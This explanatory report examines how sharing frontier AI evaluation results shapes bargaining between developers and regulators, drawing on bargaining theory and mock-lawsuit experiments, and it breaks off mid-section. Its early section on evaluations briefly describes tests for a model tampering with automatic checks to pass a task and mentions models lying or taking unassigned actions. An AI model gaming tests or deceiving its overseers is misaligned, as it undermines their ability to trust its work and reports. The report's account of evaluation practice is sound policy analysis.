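# How sharing AI evaluation results affects agreements between developers and regulators

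## What do developers and regulators agree on, and what do evaluation results add?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and they usually know more about the risks than the governments that must decide what to allow. Companies and governments settle some questions by agreement, including which tests a model undergoes before release, who may use it and what precautions the developer takes. Much of the evidence for these agreements comes from evaluations, which are tests of the model. This report examines how the chances of agreement change when a developer shares or publishes the results. No study appears to have measured that effect directly, so the report relies on bargaining theory, research in other settings and a handful of AI cases, most of them from 2026.

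### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as a filter on requests, restricted access or monitoring. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

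These invented examples illustrate three kinds of test. In a capability test, researchers might place the model in a copy of a company network with a known weakness and count how often it breaks in over a hundred attempts. In a behaviour test, they might give it a programming task that it could pass by tampering with the automatic checks, and record whether it does. In a safeguard test, specialists might spend a week trying to get the public version to help with a biological weapon, a request the developer has trained it to refuse.

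An evaluation result is the finding together with the method and conditions needed to interpret it. For example, a regulator would draw quite different conclusions from "thirty break-ins in a hundred attempts" if the testers had switched off the model's filters than if they had tested the version the public will use. A developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills may make the public version decline certain tasks, NPR reported, and one that finds the model lying or taking actions it wasn't assigned may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

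### The government bodies

Developers run many evaluations themselves and invite outside organisations to run others. Governments also have their own testers. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most records of its work use the older name. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 to evaluate advanced models before they reach the public.

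CAISI and UK AISI test models and give advice, but neither can license a model, so developers don't need their permission to release one. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and it can demand information from their developers.

The statement about licensing needs a qualification for the United States. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The next month, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If companies in practice wait for the government to finish testing before they launch, a voluntary test works much like a permit, regardless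 of what the law requires. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the arrangement is to a permit system while the text is unpublished.

### Four kinds of agreement

The word "agreement" covers arrangements of very different strength, and evaluation results do a different job in each.

In **general pledges**, companies publicly declare shared aims. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks, then developed a text in confidential discussions and published it on 4 December (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on it with others from government, universities and charities, according to Constantin (2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces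 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

Most of the ten principles concern broad values, such as that AI should serve people and the environment and that its benefits and burdens should fall fairly. One principle, on prudence at the frontier, bears directly on evaluations. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) summarizes it as requiring rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Press accounts mention no designated tester and no result that would stop a release, and Ditchley did not aim to write a system of regulation.

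It is not clear who signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear whether the text is binding. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. On either account, a company that ignored the principles would risk some embarrassment, but no other penalty has been reported.

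In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The White House task force later set dates and expects the evaluation partnerships by 31 December. LaCasse found no known consequence for a company that misses the deadline.

In a voluntary testing agreement, a developer promises a government tester access to its models. CAISI has had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. These agreements exist to produce evaluation results. NIST's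 stated aims are information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities. It announced no penalty for a developer that holds a model back.

Safety bodies may not get access to a model before its release. UK AISI told members of Parliament in September 2026 that neither it nor any other safety body outside the United States had received Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. It is uncertain whether Anthropic was free to share the model with them. Conner lists, among the open questions about the American framework, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

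In a **settlement over one model's release**, a developer and a government body agree on when the model comes out, who gets it first, which safeguards stay on, and what further testing follows. The promise is narrow, so a breach is comparatively easy to spot. If the terms are in a contract or a legal order, the government can respond to a breach by going to court. If they rest on an informal understanding, it can only use its other powers or negotiate harder over the next model. Evaluation results matter more directly here than in a general pledge, because both sides are arguing about what this model can do and whether its safeguards will hold.

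Legislators or the executive impose **legal duties** on developers without needing their agreement, and a firm that breaches one may face a fine or an order. In the US, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to give the federal government the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act is the main example now in force, though NPR noted that it recommends but does not require that large developers engage outside evaluators.

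Even when the law imposes a duty, the regulator and the firm still have to negotiate what would satisfy it, because lawmakers write in general terms. In these compliance negotiations, evaluation results serve as evidence of whether the firm has done enough.

### Four terms from bargaining, with a house sale

A seller might accept no less than £280,000 for her house, and a buyer might pay no more than £300,000. Those figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no agreement. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale, and that range is the scope for agreement.

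The seller has lived in the house and knows that the cellar floods every winter, but the buyer does not. This is an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. The buyer also has an information advantage, because only he knows the most he would pay.

Breakdown is the failure to reach an agreement, whether or not acceptable terms existed. The two cases look the same from outside. The buyer might refuse to go above £275,000 because he believes the seller will give way, and lose the house even though a higher price would have suited both. Or he might commission a survey, learn that repairs will cost £40,000, and lower his limit to £260,000. If the seller still insists on £280,000, no price suits both.

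Talks over a frontier model have the same structure, except that the terms are a set of conditions instead of a price. The developer's reservation point is the most demanding set of conditions it would accept, and the regulator's is the weakest set it would accept. Both depend on what happens if the talks fail. CAISI cannot forbid a release, so if talks fail the model may come out without CAISI's tests, which gives the agency reason to accept weak conditions. A regulator that can impose fines is in a stronger position, because a developer that leaves the talks is still subject to the law.

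The comparison with a survey is imperfect because a house buyer normally picks the surveyor and receives the full report, whereas the developer of a frontier model commonly decides which outside evaluators get access and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that in dealings with evaluators the companies "have all the bargaining power".

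### What each side knows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers have and could report to governments, including current and upcoming training runs, expected uses, the results of internal and external safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and failures of the company's own risk procedures. Outsiders see little of this unless the developer tells them. As an example of the problems this causes, the paper points to the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which contained nothing about foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which today's frontier systems developed.

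Delays in announcing new capabilities widen the gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without details of its design or computing power. Soon after, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* used the term "foresight gap" to describe the British government's inability to see advances in capability coming. They expected the delay between developing a capability and announcing it to grow as companies did more testing before release. CAISI's work on unreleased models has since narrowed the gap for the US government, at least for the models CAISI receives.

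Governments also have information that developers lack. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government take part. Officials may therefore know that a particular hostile group is looking for the kind of help a model can give, which a developer would struggle to learn alone. A government also has a better idea of whether it would delay a launch or seek a new law. For example, the White House framework is unpublished, and Conner could not establish which models it covers or who has access to it. A developer that has not seen the framework must guess at part of the government's position.

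### From test to decision

A result passes through several hands before it can influence an agreement, and it can go missing or change at each stage.

Information is lost earliest when nobody runs the test. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary scheme for sharing results, but worried that even this could discourage developers from running evaluations that might reveal risks. They suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, perhaps including protection from liability. Tests that do run can also be cut back. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, although according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard in the field, 20 or more are often needed. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately had four days.

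Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports its evaluations and safeguards but may include little about how the testers reached their results. Evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what their reports include or leave out, though some organisations publish theirs in full. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is sensible for measuring raw capability, but passing on the score without that detail changes its meaning.

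The recipient may be a government body, another developer, independent experts or the public. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details of training only to governments and share findings about risks more widely. They say a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it, and do so impartially. CAISI's recent history bears on impartiality. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that someone could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, though their fear is not evidence that any finding was changed. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

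The last step is the decision, in which the tester often has no say. After a CAISI evaluation, the developer decides whether to make any "voluntary product improvements", unless another part of government steps in. Results must also arrive early enough to affect the decision. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports to reach the government at least a month before training and again a month before deployment. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. That may be enough time to adjust a filter, but it leaves little time to negotiate whether the release should go ahead.

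## How does a shared evaluation result change the bargaining?

In the house sale, the seller would take £280,000 and the buyer would pay £300,000, but each has a reason to hide their limit. She asks for more, he offers less, and sometimes they never agree on a price. A developer and a regulator can get stuck in the same way over a frontier model, and sharing an evaluation result may help by giving one side information the other already had. Economists have worked out the consequences in some detail, though for sales and lawsuits rather than for AI.

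### Why worthwhile deals fail

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which the buyer and seller of, say, a house each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, the sale goes ahead at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the house. Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between £240,000 and £340,000. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, a seller with a limit of £280,000 asks for about £291,700 and a buyer with a limit of £300,000 offers about £288,300. The offer is below the asking price, so there is no sale.

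The general rule is easier to see if £240,000 is set to 0 and £340,000 to 1. A seller whose limit is *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, and a buyer whose limit is *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. The offer meets the asking price only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼, which is £25,000 for the house. A sale is worthwhile whenever the buyer has the higher limit, which is true of half of all possible pairs, but the gap is ¼ or more in only 9/32 of all pairs, or about 28%. Roughly 44% of the worthwhile sales therefore fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the lost value is smaller, at about 16% of what perfect bargaining would produce.

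Changing the rules of the sale would not increase the total gains in this case, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. They also proved that the problem arises whenever a buyer and a seller each know their own limit but not the other's, and the two limits are independent and can fall anywhere in continuous, overlapping ranges. No procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, as long as both sides act in their own interest, either can stay away if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

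The difficulty is getting each side to state its limit honestly. A seller with a low limit will admit it only if she does at least as well as she would by claiming a high one, and a buyer with a high limit will admit it only if he does at least as well as he would by claiming a low one. In the house example, a procedure that produced every worthwhile sale would have to give each side the whole gain from the sale. The sale creates that gain only once, so an outsider would have to pay the rest, about £16,700 on average over all pairs of buyers and sellers.

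The theorem establishes only that some deals fail, not that many do. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that at most half of the gains available under full information are lost if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that people value money and the object separately and add the two values. They found that efficient trade is possible if preferences do not respond too strongly to the private information.

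The theorem also assumes that either side can refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work describing procedures that secure every worthwhile deal but force some people to take part even though they expect to lose. A developer can decline to sign a testing agreement with CAISI but cannot opt out of the EU AI Act, so the theorem applies more directly to the voluntary American arrangements.

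A developer and a regulator might bargain over two extra months of outside testing before a release. The developer knows what the delay would cost. Officials know how much they want the testing and what they could offer in return, perhaps a quicker review of the next model. An evaluation result helps officials judge how much testing the model needs, but they still don't know what the delay would cost the developer, and the developer still doesn't know how much they would concede to get the testing.

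### A regulator that makes one demand

Talks can also fail when only one side knows something the other doesn't. Bebchuk (1984) showed this for lawsuits in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*. In his model, as Daughety and Reinganum (2014) describe it in *Settlement and Trial*, the defendant knows how likely a court is to find it liable, but the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff demands a sum. Defendants with a weak case pay because they expect worse at trial, while those with a strong case refuse and go to trial, where the court discovers the truth and both sides bear the costs. Economists call this a screening model because the demand sorts defendants by the strength of their case.

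A compliance negotiation takes much the same form if the regulator can open formal proceedings. In this invented example, a regulator faces a developer that may be low-risk or high-risk. The developer knows which it is, perhaps from its own evaluations, while the regulator knows only the odds. A contested proceeding would reveal the developer's type. A low-risk developer would then lose 20 from restrictions and penalties, and a high-risk developer would lose 100. The regulator values those restrictions and penalties at the same amounts. Each side would also spend 10 on lawyers, experts and staff.

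To avoid the proceeding, a low-risk developer would accept conditions that cost it up to 30, and a high-risk developer up to 110. The regulator makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If it demands 30, every developer accepts and it gets 30. If it demands 110, high-risk developers accept, but low-risk ones refuse, and the regulator gets 10 from the proceeding, which is 20 minus its own costs of 10. If the two types are equally likely, demanding 110 brings in 60 on average. The regulator therefore demands 110, and half the cases go to a proceeding.

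In each of those breakdowns, there were terms both sides would have accepted. The regulator gets only 10 from a proceeding against a low-risk developer, and the developer would have accepted anything up to 30, so any terms between 10 and 30 would have suited both. They failed to agree because the regulator could not tell this developer from a high-risk one, which would gladly have accepted the same lenient terms.

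The regulator does better with the tough demand whenever the chance of facing a high-risk developer is above 20%. Daughety (1997), in *Settlement*, derives the general condition for a lawsuit with the roles reversed, where the plaintiff has the secret and the defendant makes the offer. The threshold is the two sides' combined costs divided by the sum of those costs and the gap between the two types' stakes. Here that is 20 divided by 100. The regulator therefore has more reason to be lenient when a fight is expensive, and more reason to risk the tough demand when the two types of developer differ widely.

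Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not cover this example, because only one side has a secret and there are two types of developer instead of a continuous range. They warn that the theorem can fail when only a few separate values are possible. If a seller's minimum price is either 1 or 4 and a buyer's maximum is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile sale. A demand of 30 would likewise lead to agreement in every case here, but the regulator doesn't make it because the gamble gives it a better result on average.

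High-risk developers settle, so the developers that end up in proceedings are the safe ones. This pattern depends on the regulator knowing nothing about the individual case. Klerman, Lee and Liu modelled lawsuits in which both sides have partial and related information, and found that close cases were generally more likely to go to trial than extreme ones. A regulator with some test results of its own might therefore end up in proceedings mostly with medium-risk developers.

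### Who keeps the gain?

Suppose the developer now shares an exact result. The regulator demands 30 from a low-risk developer and 110 from a high-risk one, both accept, and negotiations never break down. The regulator's average return rises from 60 to 70. The extra 10 comes from avoiding breakdowns, which used to waste 20 in half the cases.

Developers get none of the gain from sharing. Without sharing, a low-risk developer loses 30 in the proceeding, including its own costs. With sharing, it gives up 30 in conditions. A high-risk developer gives up 110 either way. Sharing also takes staff time and may expose trade secrets, so on these numbers a low-risk developer would rather keep the result to itself.

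A high-risk developer can have a much stronger reason for secrecy. If only one developer in ten is high-risk, the regulator demands 30 from everyone, and a high-risk developer saves 80 by keeping quiet. Daughety and Reinganum call such savings "information rents".

The rents also appear when potential losses vary continuously across developers. If a developer could lose anything from 20 to 100 in a proceeding, with every figure equally likely, the regulator does best by demanding 90. Only developers that stand to lose 80 or more accept, so negotiations fail in three-quarters of cases. The riskiest developer gives up 90 but would have accepted a demand of 110, so it would lose another 20 by sharing an exact result.

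Compulsory disclosure has a similar effect in Joel Sobel's 1989 model. The defendant makes an offer, and if the plaintiff refuses it, the defendant must reveal its information before the plaintiff makes a demand. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, disclosure always makes a trial less likely, the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off. Sobel also noted that if both sides had to reveal everything before bargaining, they would certainly settle.

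Whether a developer has reason to volunteer a result depends largely on who proposes the terms. In 1986 Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde analysed lawsuits in which the informed side makes the proposal, and the same approach works with the invented numbers. The regulator would get 10 from a proceeding against a low-risk developer and 90 from one against a high-risk developer, so those are the lowest terms it would accept from each. A low-risk developer would like to offer 10. But a high-risk developer would also offer 10 if it expected the regulator to agree, so the regulator has to reject most offers of 10 to discourage high-risk developers from posing as low-risk ones.

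With these numbers, the regulator can accept only one in five offers of 10. At that rate, a high-risk developer does no better by pretending to be low-risk than by openly offering 90. A low-risk developer gives up 10 in one case out of five and loses 30 in a proceeding in the other four, for an average loss of 26. If it could share an exact result, it would settle for 10 every time. In this example the low-risk developer keeps the whole gain from sharing, so it has a strong reason to show its results.

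A regulator may also drop the matter after seeing a favourable result. If a proceeding cost the regulator 25 instead of 10, the regulator would lose 5 by pursuing a developer it knew to be low-risk, so the developer could refuse all conditions. Daughety and Reinganum point out that most settlement models exclude this possibility by assuming that the plaintiff would go to trial if bargaining failed.

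The two sides may also plan the disclosure together. Robert Mnookin and Robert Wilson modelled litigants who can each sample the other's private information before they negotiate. Under that model's assumptions, both sides favour the plan for sampling and settling that has the largest combined expected gain. A developer and a regulator might similarly agree in advance on the tests and on what would follow from each possible result. Without such a plan, the regulator must decide how to interpret a developer's silence, and a developer that expects its silence to raise suspicion has a further reason to share.

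### When the result may be wrong

A real evaluation can mislabel a model, for instance when testers have only a few days for work that needs weeks. Suppose the test labels a developer low-risk or high-risk and is right equally often for both types. The regulator sees the label, revises its estimate of how likely the developer is to be high-risk, and then makes its demand.

If the developer is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, a favourable label from a test that is 75% accurate lowers the chance of high risk from 50% to 25%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the regulator demands 110 whatever the label, and half the negotiations break down, as they would without the result.

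At 80% accuracy, a favourable label lowers the chance that a developer is high-risk to exactly 20%. The two demands are then equally good for the regulator, and if it chooses the lenient one, every developer with a favourable label settles. Talks then break down only with low-risk developers that the test wrongly labels high-risk, which make up 10% of all cases.

The regulator's average return is still 60 and low-risk developers still lose 30, so neither gains from this apparently large improvement. The whole saving goes to the high-risk developers that the test wrongly clears, each of which gives up 30 instead of 110. A regulator that cared about safety would hesitate to call this a success, because 10% of all cases now end with a high-risk developer on terms meant for a low-risk one.

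The same test does harm if only 10% of developers are high-risk. Without a result, the regulator demands 30 and no negotiations break down. With an 80% accurate result, 26% of developers get an unfavourable label: 8% who are high-risk and 18% who are not. A developer with this label therefore has about a 31% chance of being high-risk, which is enough to make the regulator demand 110. The 18% who are wrongly labelled refuse, so negotiations break down in 18% of cases. The regulator would still act on the label, because doing so raises its average return from 30 to 32.8.

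| Share of developers that are high-risk | Shared result | Regulator's demand | Cases that break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 110 | 50% |
| 50% | 75% accurate | 110 whatever the label | 50% |
| 50% | 80% accurate | 30 or 110, by label | 10% |
| 50% | Exact | 30 or 110, by label | 0% |
| 10% | None | 30 | 0% |
| 10% | 80% accurate | 30 or 110, by label | 18% |
| 10% | Exact | 30 or 110, by label | 0% |

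When high-risk developers are this rare, a test less than about 69% accurate does no damage, because the regulator doesn't trust an unfavourable label enough to change its demand. Just above that level, the regulator acts on labels that are still wrong fairly often, and bargaining breaks down in nearly 28% of cases. That share then falls steadily to zero as the test approaches perfect accuracy.

### Revealing a limit, moving it, or leaving it alone

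In the example so far, the developer already knew its own risk. Sharing the result showed the regulator the developer's reservation point but did not change it. A low-risk developer would accept conditions costing up to 30 both before and after the regulator saw the result. People who expect more openness to produce more agreement usually have this effect in mind.

Both sides can also learn something new from a result and change the terms they would accept. Suppose releasing a model is worth 80 to its developer, and the regulator would allow it with safeguards costing 40. A late test then finds that the model can break into well-defended networks without help, and the regulator now requires safeguards costing at least 120. The developer would rather shelve the model than spend 120 on a release worth 80, so no terms are acceptable to both. If the test is right and the safeguards are necessary,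 the talks should fail, and judging the evaluation by the number of agreements would wrongly count that outcome as a loss. A result can also make a release possible. If a test showed that a cheap filter holds up, the regulator might lower the required spending from 120 to 40.

A shared result can move the limits, leave room for a deal, and still make breakdown more likely. In the earlier example of a single demand, suppose that 15% of developers are high-risk. The regulator demands 30 and every case settles. Then a published result strengthens the case against the whole industry, so that low-risk developers would lose 40 in a proceeding instead of 20, and high-risk developers 200 instead of 100. The costs of holding a proceeding are unchanged, but the gap between the two types has doubled. The regulator now does better with the tough demand if more than about 11% of developers are high-risk,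 down from 20%. It therefore demands 210, which low-risk developers refuse, and 85% of cases break down even though all of them could have settled.

Thomas Jeitschko and Byung-Cheol Kim reached a related conclusion about preliminary injunctions, which are orders a plaintiff can seek before trial. In Daughety and Reinganum's account of the model, a ruling that is informative about the merits makes settlement more likely overall, but a ruling in the plaintiff's favour makes settlement less likely than an uninformative one would.

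Finally, a result may not resolve the dispute because the two sides disagree about values. A developer and a regulator could both accept that a model raises a skilled attacker's success rate from 10% to 15%. The developer might think the benefit to people defending their networks outweighs this, and the regulator might not. A more precise test would settle whether the figure is 15% or 14%, but not this disagreement. It could still save time by ending the argument over facts, and the two sides might then look for terms that serve both aims, such as giving defenders access first. Some parties also want their day in court, which Daughety and Reinganum list alongside private information as an explanation for failed settlements.

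### How far the example fits real negotiations

The regulator in the example can make only one demand. If a developer refused a demand of 110, a real regulator could lower it to 30. But high-risk developers would expect this and refuse 110 as well, so the higher demand would be much less effective and the talks would take longer. The example also leaves out later negotiations over new models. A developer that shares a bad result today may face closer scrutiny for years, or may earn a reputation for candour that helps it later.

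A regulator can only guess what a month's delay means to a developer with a launch date and a competitor close behind, and can learn very little about this from evaluation results. The cost of delay matters even when nothing else is hidden. Daughety describes a model by Gyu Ho Wang, Jeong-Yoo Kim and Jong-Goo Yi in which the defendant pays a cost for every round that talks continue. If that cost is high enough, the defendant has to offer more than the plaintiff's prospects at trial would justify.

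The most unrealistic assumption is probably that the regulator only wants to get as much as possible from each case. A regulator that only wanted to avoid wasted proceedings would demand 30 from everyone, and no case would break down. High-risk developers would then face too light a demand, which a safety regulator could hardly accept.

The example also assumes that a condition costing the developer 30 is worth 30 to the public. In practice, an inexpensive filter may prevent a great deal of harm, while an expensive reporting duty may prevent almost none. An evaluation can therefore also help by showing which safeguards achieve the most for their cost, a benefit the example leaves out.

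A breakdown in bargaining can have benefits. Daughety notes that trials develop the law, and that the prospect of a trial may make people take more care beforehand. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are new and broadly worded, so a contested case that clarified one of them could be worth more than the two sides spent on it.

The assumption that a proceeding uncovers the truth is also questionable. Daughety and Reinganum say that models with a fallible court are rarer and suggest more work on them. A frontier model's developer may not know how dangerous the model is, and a panel of officials may judge the danger no better than the evaluators did. In the United States, CAISI cannot threaten developers with a proceeding, so it has much less to bargain with than the regulator in the example.

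### A model of AI regulation without private information

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled AI regulation directly, but their question was which companies a safety rule should cover. Their model has a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the generalist invests in the technology, and the specialist improves on it. If either company stays out, both earn nothing.

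One finding is that a weak rule that applies only to specialists can reduce safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2, and makes a profit of 3.

Now the regulator requires specialists to deliver a safety level of at least 1.9. The generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to provide all of it. The specialist spends 3.61 to earn 3.8, which is slightly better than staying out. The generalist also gets 3.8, up from 3, while the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

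Well-chosen rules for both companies have the opposite effect. Without rules, each company underinvests because it pays the full cost of its safety work but receives half the revenue. If the regulator requires 2 units of safety from the generalist and 4 in the finished product, each company adds 2 and earns 4. Safety doubles, and both companies are better off than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues describe such rules as a commitment device because the rules hold each company to an investment that pays off only if the other invests too.

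This is encouraging for agreement, because companies may have reason to welcome a rule that also binds their partners. But the model cannot show how a shared evaluation result would change bargaining with a regulator. In the model, the regulator announces its rules without negotiating, and the two companies bargain only with each other, over revenue. Neither company has private information about risk, and the strict penalties for falling short can be applied only if someone can measure safety.

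A real regulator would need evaluation results to apply the model's conclusions. It could recognise 1.9 as a weak requirement only if it knew that the companies would have reached 2 without a rule. If it believed they would stop at 1.5, it would mistake the rule for an improvement.

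## Do two sides that see the same evidence agree more often?

In the screening model, every case settles once the developer shares an exact result, because the regulator then knows which type of developer it faces. This prediction depends on both sides drawing the same conclusion from the result. In experiments, most of them mock lawsuits, people often draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

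### One case file, two forecasts

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues asked undergraduates and law students to negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car (*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, 1993). One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same file, so neither had private information about the case.

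In this and later experiments with the case, the players also predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants', according to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). The larger the gap between a pair's predictions, the less likely they were to settle.

Different expectations about an award can rule out a deal. Suppose a hearing would cost each side $10,000. A plaintiff who expects an award of $50,000 will accept no less than $40,000, and a defendant who expects an award of $20,000 will pay no more than $30,000, so no payment is acceptable to both. If both had expected $35,000, any payment between $25,000 and $45,000 would have been acceptable.

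*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether the link between biased predictions and failed talks had another cause. Stubborn people, for instance, might both predict extreme awards and refuse to compromise. In the experiment, some people knew from the start which side they would play, while others found out only after reading the whole file. Those who found out afterwards made closer predictions and settled more often. Since both groups read the same file, the bias must have entered as people read it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the information.

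The *Creating Convergence* experiment shows how large the effect can be. Forty-nine pairs of MBA students negotiated over a claim for $100,000. Both students in a pair knew they had the same 27 pages. They had 30 minutes, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to reach one, the plaintiff received the judge's actual award of $30,560, a figure the students didn't know. The outcome counted towards their course grades.

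All the students had the same evidence. In the 26 pairs that negotiated in the ordinary way, the plaintiff's prediction was on average $21,783 above the defendant's, and nine pairs (35%) never settled. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, and only one pair (4%) failed to settle. Their legal costs averaged $13,478, compared with $27,308 for the pairs that negotiated in the ordinary way.

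Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the exercise. It warned students that disputants often get a worse ruling than they expected, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. But when the researchers had earlier only told people about the bias, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed, because people expected their opponent to be biased and thought themselves immune.

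Most of the participants were students, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that lawyers or officials would do better. They cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may have the same bias, and they point out that a negotiator who loses a case can always blame the judge rather than the bias. They acknowledge that their experiment left out many features of real negotiation, such as parties who want to set a precedent and agents who bargain for someone else. Both apply to a regulator facing its first case under a new law.

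### When more information widens the gap

The mock lawsuits held the evidence constant, whereas *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Loewenstein and Moore, 2004) examines what happens when the two sides exchange information during a dispute. In the experiment, exchanging information that was open to several interpretations drove expectations further apart and delayed settlement, but expectations converged when the information had only one obvious interpretation.

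Some evaluation results are more open to interpretation than others. Suppose a model with its filters off succeeds in thirty of a hundred attempted break-ins. The developer may think the figure doesn't apply to the public version, while the regulator may take it as a measure of what an attacker could do after getting round the filters. Both readings are reasonable, and each suits the side that holds it, so sharing the figure could push the two sides further apart. They would have much less to argue about if the evaluation found that the filter failed to load on one in five requests.

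However, in a settlement experiment reported by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, giving both parties more information about the case made settlement more likely. This would fit with Loewenstein and Moore's result if the extra information left little room for conflicting interpretations, but that is a guess. In the same experiment, lawyers who did not bear the cost of going to court settled less often, though they won larger amounts when they did settle. Officials, too, seldom lose anything personally when a release is delayed, so better evidence may not be enough to make them compromise.

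Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Pay talks often depend on what comparable districts pay, and each side has some freedom to choose the districts that suit it. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the districts may explain part of its findings, and negotiators may have named districts for tactical reasons without believing they were comparable. Developers and regulators can also choose comparisons that suit them. A developer might compare its model's hacking score with a rival model's that is already on sale and conclude that the release adds little risk, while a regulator might compare it with what attackers could do a year ago.

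Biased views of fairness can also prolong a dispute that eventually ends in agreement. In Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, negotiators who failed to settle went into a simulated strike that cost both sides money. The more each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, the longer the strikes lasted. Counting only final breakdowns would miss these delays, which might postpone a developer's launch by months.

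### Knowing what the other side stands to gain

The shared information discussed so far has been about the facts of the dispute. The economist Alvin Roth and his co-workers studied what happens when bargainers learn how much a deal is worth to the other side.

In their games, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and if the players did not agree before time ran out, both got nothing. If one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5, an even split is worth $10 on average to the first player and $2.50 to the second. For both to expect the same average amount, $4, the second player needs 80 tickets.

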